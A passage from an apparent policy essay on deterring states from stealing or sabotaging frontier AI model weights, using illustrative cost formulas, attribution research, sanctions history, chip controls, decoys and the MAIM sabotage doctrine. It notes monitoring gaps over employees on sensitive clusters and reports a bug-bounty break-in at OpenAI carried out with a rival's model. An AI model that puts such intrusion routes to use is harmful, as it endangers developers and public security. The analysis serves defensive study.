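Anthropic disputed how the article characterised the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is fair, but an outsider could miss a company's worst gaps as well as its best defences. OpenAI has not publicly replied to the article, and Reuters could not independently verify it.

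Anthropic's own documents support the general conclusion. As Faisal recounts, the company's August 2026 risk report said its security was inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It placed sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together previously unknown flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, adds more specifically that offline monitoring did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive computing clusters. That gap would help a state looking for an insider.

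CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. The attempt was part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*), so it also shows a company paying outsiders to find flaws before an enemy does. Getting into some of a company's systems falls far short of reaching its weights, but if a small firm can get in, the first steps of an attack would probably cost a state little.

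OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring people who know how states operate. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times article which reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence community to monitor its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

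These appointments address the human routes, where a floor is most likely. They match RAND's advice that a security team facing states needs people who have dealt with them. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". But experienced staff can't make up for missing hardware or networks that remain connected.

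Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wants companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access. These measures could slow model development. She thinks the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and government expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

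An initial s of 50% could be a reasonable guess for the illustrative developer above, an SL3 company facing a state. If so, the company is at the top of the spending table, where the next few hundred million dollars lower s substantially under all three formulas. It doesn't need to know where the floor is before spending that money.

### Holding out for a while, or not at all

There are two views on whether any developer could withstand a top-priority state operation. The optimistic view is that a well-prepared company probably could for a limited time, and the SL5 Task Force's work depends on something like this view. The pessimistic view is that nobody can protect a file in constant use, because the people, machines and suppliers that use it will eventually give a determined state a way in. The most pessimistic of RAND's experts went further and doubted that any system would be a serious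 obstacle.

The next table tests the optimistic view for a developer that has spent $1 billion on defence and a state that makes 20 independent attempts a year without giving up. The number of attempts is illustrative, like the other figures.

| How spending lowers s | Chance of theft within 3 months | Within 1 year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Floor of 0.5% | 3% | 10% | 42% |
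| Inverse | 21% | 61% | 99% |

With halving, defence works better than the optimists claim. A state with a G of $10 billion would not start, because s is below its threshold of 0.1%, and the developer could hold out for years. The floor fits the optimistic view best, because the state isn't deterred but will probably fail for several months and has a good chance of succeeding over several years. With the inverse formula, there is a considerable risk of theft even within three months.

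The table assumes that the state learns nothing from failure and that each attempt is a standard operation costing $10 million. Both assumptions favour the developer. A single $1 billion operation, for example, might have a much higher chance of success. However, the table also does not account for the developer detecting the state's attempts and improving its defences afterwards.

The pessimistic view depends on how constant use affects s. Suppose that, for the same security spending, a model with millions of users is four times as easy to steal as an isolated one. Under the halving formula, the developer can offset this by spending another $200 million, so the pessimists are wrong. Under the inverse formula, the price of deterrence roughly quadruples. Under the formula with a floor, constant use raises the floor from 0.5% to 2%, which reduces the largest G the developer can deter from $2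 billion to $500 million. More spending can't restore the old limit, because the extra exposure comes from the staff, suppliers and connections that the service needs.

The pessimists therefore have the stronger case for models that serve the public. RAND implicitly concedes part of their argument, since it exempts models in production use from the complete isolation it demands at SL5. The optimists have the stronger case for a model that a few dozen people use on an isolated network, because even though it is also in constant use, far fewer people and connections can undermine its defences. No company is known to have built such a system for its frontier models, so the optimists are describing what a developer might achieve around 2028.

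The value of protecting a model for a limited time depends on what the state wants. With the 0.5% floor, a state that needs one particular model within three months has about a 3% chance of getting it. A state that would accept any leading model can try for the next one after each failure, so the developer has to protect every new model, and the state's chance of success over five years is 42%.

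## Lowering the prize and punishing the theft

Once a developer has reached its vulnerability floor, spending more on defence won't deter a state that values the weights highly enough. Governments might still deter such a state by punishing attempts at theft, and both governments and developers might deter it by making stolen weights less useful.

### The attack condition with a penalty

As before, q is the chance that the victim's side traces an attempt, and F is the penalty that follows. Another attempt is worth making only if

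s × G > c + q × F

These illustrative figures continue the example with a floor of 0.5%. The developer has spent $1 billion, which leaves s at 0.55%. The weights are worth $10 billion to the state, and an attempt costs it $10 million. Each attempt brings the state $55 million on average, so it attacks. A 10% chance of a $500 million penalty would raise the average cost of an attempt to $60 million, and the state wouldn't attack. The developer could then deter the state with s at 0.6%, which costs about $0.9 billion. Without the penalty, it would have to reduce s to 0.1%, which is below the floor and can't be reached at any price.

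A $500 million penalty can protect a $10 billion prize because the state is also penalized for failed attempts. It would need about 180 attempts for each success, and the expected penalties for those attempts total about $9 billion. This result would change under a different punishment rule.

| When the government punishes the state | Deterrence threshold (s) | What the state does when s is 0.55% |
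|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.1% | Attacks, with an expected profit of $5.1 billion |
| After every attempt it traces | 0.6% | Stays away |
| Only after thefts that succeed | 0.1% | Attacks |
| Once, however many attempts the state makes | No fixed threshold | Attacks, with an expected profit of at least $4.6 billion |

To deter this state by punishing only successful thefts, the government would need to impose a penalty of about $82 billion. Real punishments are more like those in the last two rows. They usually come after the damage is done, and a state already under heavy sanctions has less to lose from its next attempt.

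### Identifying the thief

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes three mistakes a victim can make: seeing an attack where there was none, missing a real one, and blaming the wrong party. In 1998, for example, the US Defense Department at first blamed Iraq for network intrusions that were the work of three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

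Attackers also affect each other's chance of punishment. If one state attacks more often, it becomes the likelier suspect for any attack, so the others run less risk and attack more too. American authorities say Russian military intelligence exploited this at the 2018 Winter Olympics by attacking from North Korean internet addresses. Few states could carry out a top-priority operation against a frontier developer, which limits the number of suspects, but if two of them want the same model, each can avoid blame more easily because the other is also a plausible suspect.

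Baliga and colleagues find that better attribution can even weaken deterrence when a defender pursues too much certainty. Suppose a government retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who was responsible. After half of a state's attacks, it finds evidence that makes it 80% sure, so q is 50%. A new forensic test then splits the cases in which it was 80% sure into two equal groups, leaving it 95% sure in one and 65% sure in the other. The government no longer retaliates in the second group, so it makes fewer false accusations, but q falls to about 30% and attacking it becomes safer.

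Baliga and colleagues also find that deterrence improves if the defender commits to a retaliation policy in advance. The policy should be toughest on the adversaries that respond most to threats, who may not be the most aggressive. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender that can't reliably identify who attacked it can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling that it can retaliate, even though the attacker can't verify the signal.

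### Charges, sanctions and retaliation

The United States has often answered state hacking with criminal charges. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020) lists 25 sets of charges, unsealed by May 2019, against hackers linked to five countries, including seven sets against hackers linked to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), an American think tank, notes that arrests have been the exception and that the charges mainly make hacking operations public. They may also discourage individuals from working for certain states, which would raise c a little by making skilled staff harder to hire.

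Arrests hurt a state more than indictments do. In June 2014 Canadian authorities arrested Su Bin, who worked at a small aerospace firm and had helped Chinese military hackers find valuable files on American aircraft. *Persistent Enforcement* cites later reporting that Chinese officials took his arrest more seriously than the much better-known indictment of five army officers a month before. Hackers who stay at home are hard to arrest, but someone who recruits an insider or enters a building may go to prison, so the threat of arrest adds the most risk to these human and physical routes.

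Charges also take a long time. American prosecutors did not charge Russian officers over the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee until the summer of 2018. Public accusations can be slow too. The September 2026 advisory on distillation, which Townsend (2026) covered in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, came nearly two years after the campaigns it describes began. Stolen weights may give a state an advantage for only about six months, so the state could use up the benefit long before any punishment.

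Economic sanctions can be a heavier penalty, but governments apply them unevenly. *The U.S. Playbook for Digital Warfare* (Friedman, 2026) argues that sanctions and prosecutions raise an adversary's costs without necessarily stopping its operations. The Treasury did not sanction the Chinese hackers the Justice Department charged with stealing data on nearly 150 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax, and its reasons are not public. In December 2025 the White House backed away from sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security, reportedly to preserve a trade truce (CNAS, *America's Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security*, 2025). A penalty large enough to deter a major trading partner is also expensive for the country that imposes it. If a state thinks its victim will impose the penalty only one time in four, the penalty it expects is a quarter of the full one.

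Retaliation in kind can be difficult too. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, point out that after North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the United States had no comparable target to hit in North Korea. A country whose leading model has been stolen has the same problem if the thief has no model worth stealing.

Edwards and colleagues also explain why a victim may not accuse its attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that the victim gains 4 from an accusation that hurts the attacker, loses 6 from one that doesn't, and loses 1 by staying silent. It should accuse only if the accusation has more than a 50% chance of hurting the attacker. In their game, an attacker that blame can't hurt always attacks, and better attribution rarely helps the victim. Only a smaller gain from attacking or a heavier loss from blame deters the attacker.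 This conclusion is too pessimistic for a well-defended developer, because the game assumes that attacks require no resources and always succeed.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping is the best test of whether threats reduce state espionage. Both promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. According to Segal and Laskai in *A New Old Threat*, news reports that summer suggested that the United States was ready to sanction Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent a high-ranking official to negotiate.

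Network compromises by the Chinese groups that the security company FireEye tracked fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline seems to have begun before the agreement, and China was reorganising its military hacking units at the time. MIT Technology Review also reports a theory that purely commercial theft may never have been a priority for the central government. Some hacking may also have moved to other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a finding by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

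By 2018 several security companies were reporting new Chinese attacks on American firms. An Australian study from that year, cited by Segal, found that China was clearly or probably violating its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency also thought China was violating the American agreement, but said the number of attacks had dropped (South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*). CNAS (2018) found fairly limited evidence of blatant violations, partly because the terms were so ambiguous.

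Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have wanted only to stop getting caught, and so moved the work from noisy military hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. If so, China responded to the threat by lowering q in the attack condition. The threat may still have raised c, since careful operations need better staff. The record therefore supports only the claim that a specific threat of heavy sanctions won a promise and may have contributed to a temporary fall in attacks.

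The promise might not protect model weights even if both sides kept it. It covers only theft for commercial advantage, and a state could say it wanted the model for national security.

### Why governments tolerate spying

The Obama administration treated hacking for national security as something all states do. A government that spies on others has an interest in keeping the penalties for spying low, because its own agencies would face them too. After Edward Snowden disclosed American surveillance, Beijing called American complaints about Chinese hacking hypocritical.

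The damage from spying is also less visible. The Sony attack, by contrast, destroyed about 70% of the company's computers, and Friedman traces the US cyber sanctions system to the response to that attack. China stole personal records on more than 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, but none of the cases that *Persistent Enforcement* covers includes explicit charges against the hackers for that theft. The loss was serious, but such records are a traditional target for intelligence services.

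Weight theft looks like spying, since the thief only copies a file, but the loss could be much greater than from most spying. If governments want to punish it like a destructive attack, they need to say so beforehand. Otherwise a state considering theft will probably expect the mild response that other thefts have received.

### Making stolen weights less useful

The value of stolen weights depends partly on how many chips a state has to run them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes tracking advanced chips and adding features that reveal their location, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states. A state with large data centres would lose only the least valuable uses of a stolen model. In the earlier valuation by use, intelligence work accounted for $4.3 billion of G and industry for $0.9 billion. If export controls halved the chips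 available to industry, G would fall only from $5.2 billion to about $4.8 billion, because the state would supply its intelligence services first. Controls that also slowed the state's own training could raise G.

Another option is to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips hold the decryption keys. A stolen file is then useless until the thief gets a key or an unencrypted copy. After that, the weights will run in any suitable data centre, so a state that owns one has to defeat the protection only once. The protection can still be useful if defeating it takes time. In the illustrative $6 billion valuation, theft saved the state six months. If defeating the protection took four of those months, G would fall to $2 billion, and if it took all six, G would be zero. Current chips offer weak protection because a state could buy approved ones and study them for as long as it liked. What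 it learned would also shorten the delay the next time.

Keeping fewer copies lowers s by giving the state fewer places to look for a mistake, though it does not lower G, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose each site with a copy has a 10% chance of a serious weakness that the developer hasn't noticed. The chance that at least one site has such a weakness is 88% with 20 sites and 27% with three. Keeping fewer copies helps equally against states with and without their own data centres, because it works before the theft.

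A developer could also lower G by selling the state access to the model as an alternative to theft. But that would give the state part of what the developer wanted to protect.

### When a state wants to stop the project

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state may want to stop a rival's AI project rather than copy it. They expect other states to feel threatened if one country comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That country might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate everyone else. To prevent both, rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. Rivals could start with covert interference and go on to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,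 or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

The argument depends on sabotage being much easier than protection. Hendrycks and colleagues note that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

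*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, and cites precedents such as the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme. But it says the threats are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and has the means to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race, but warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which it regards as dangerously unstable. A single act of sabotage also might not delay a project for long. By Slayton's account, Stuxnet set Iran's programme back by less than three months.

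Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection for weights against terrorists, but they also recommend that states agree not to fortify their largest data centres. They compare this to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that both nuclear powers stayed vulnerable. Security spending can't easily serve both aims, because vetting staff and isolating networks protect a project against sabotage as well as theft.

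For a saboteur, the gain in the attack condition is B, the most a state would pay to stop or delay the project. B depends on how much the state fears the finished model, so chip limits and hardware locks don't reduce it. A state with few chips could have a low G and a high B. Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion to such a state and delaying the project is worth $15 billion. An attempt at either costs $100 million and succeeds 2% of the time. Theft would bring in $20 million per attempt on average, so the state doesn't try it. Sabotage would bring in $300 million, which makes it worth trying even with a 30% chance of a $500 million penalty. At the same 30% chance, the penalty would have to be about $670 million to deter it.

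A saboteur also has different routes. Nothing has to leave the building, so a limit on outgoing data gives no protection. The power supply, the cooling system and the supply of chips all become targets, although a thief would have little use for them. Keeping fewer copies can even help a saboteur. If each copy independently has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of destruction, the two risks move in opposite directions:

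| Copies of the weights | Chance that a thief gets at least one | Chance that a saboteur destroys all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.01% |

Hendrycks and colleagues put weight theft on the same step of their escalation ladder as covert sabotage, above ordinary spying on a developer's staff and offices. Theft and sabotage may also be substitutes, because a state with its own copy of a model has less to fear from a rival's lead. A developer that made theft impossible could therefore give the state a stronger reason to attack the project.

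### What to reveal about defences and their value

The earlier compromise between deterrence and secrecy was to publicise the overall strength of the defences and hide the details, but it is hard to make such a claim believable. Edwards and colleagues observe that states have an incentive to exaggerate their cyber capabilities, whereas the nuclear powers had proved their weapons in tests. A developer has the same incentive to exaggerate its security, so a state should discount the developer's own claims. An independent certificate would be more convincing if the inspectors had full access and kept the details secret.

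An attacker can infer what an asset is worth from a defender's secrecy. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) studies a defender who can disclose its defences truthfully, keep them secret or lie about them. In one two-period version, the asset is worth either 10 or 20, and only the defender knows which. The attacker starts out 90% sure that it is worth 10. If an attack costs 2, the attacker attacks in both periods whatever the defender does, and if it costs 6, it never attacks. In both cases the defender might as well tell the truth, which is cheapest. If an attack costs 4, a defender with the less valuable asset pays 1 for secrecy in the first period. The attacker concludes that the asset is worth only 10 and does not attack in the second.

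This result looks fragile, because a defender with the more valuable asset would like to be mistaken for one with the less valuable asset. Copying that defender's secrecy would cost it 1 but save it about 7 by avoiding the second attack. In another version, where the attacker is unsure how effective the defences are, weak defenders do copy the secrecy of strong ones. At an attack cost of 6, they do so a third of the time, and the attacker attacks secretive defenders 85% of the time. A developer that stays silent about its security therefore can't be sure how a state will interpret the silence.

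Visible spending can also reveal how valuable the weights are. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has an unreleased model worth $10 billion to it, and a 90% chance that the developer's best model is worth $1 billion. Its expected gain from a successful theft is $1.9 billion. With the 0.5% floor and attempts that cost $10 million, $1.1 billion of defence is enough to deter it. If it knew the model was worth $10 billion, no amount of defence would deter it.

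Deterring a state from a $1 billion prize costs only $660 million. If developers with ordinary models spend that much, a developer that spends $1.1 billion reveals that its model is more valuable. A standard requiring every developer to spend $1.1 billion would hide the difference, but those with ordinary models would spend $440 million more than they need to. The standard would also fail if the state could learn the model's value another way, such as from an employee.

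Both sides could also spread the false estimates that Ebel and Mitra mention. A developer would like states to underestimate G, but this is hard to achieve while telling customers and investors how capable its models are.

A state can gain by making the developer think it values the weights either less or more than it does. Appearing to value them at half their true worth would give the state the 50% chance of a breach calculated earlier for a developer that underestimates G. In the contest model, exaggeration can work too. The earlier developer with a loss of $100 million would spend $40 million to deter a state whose gain is $40 million. If the developer believed the gain was $400 million, it would give up on deterrence and spend only $6.25 million, leaving the state with a 60% chance of getting the weights.

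Segal and Laskai suggest planting fake data on networks so that hackers can't tell what is useful. A developer could do this with decoy copies of its weights. A state with its own data centre could identify a decoy by running it, but it would have to copy the file out first, which may take months if the developer limits outgoing data. With three decoys for every real copy, a thief who can't tell them apart picks a real one a quarter of the time. This reduces s as much as another $200 million of defence in the halving example, unless the thief has an insider who knows which file is real.
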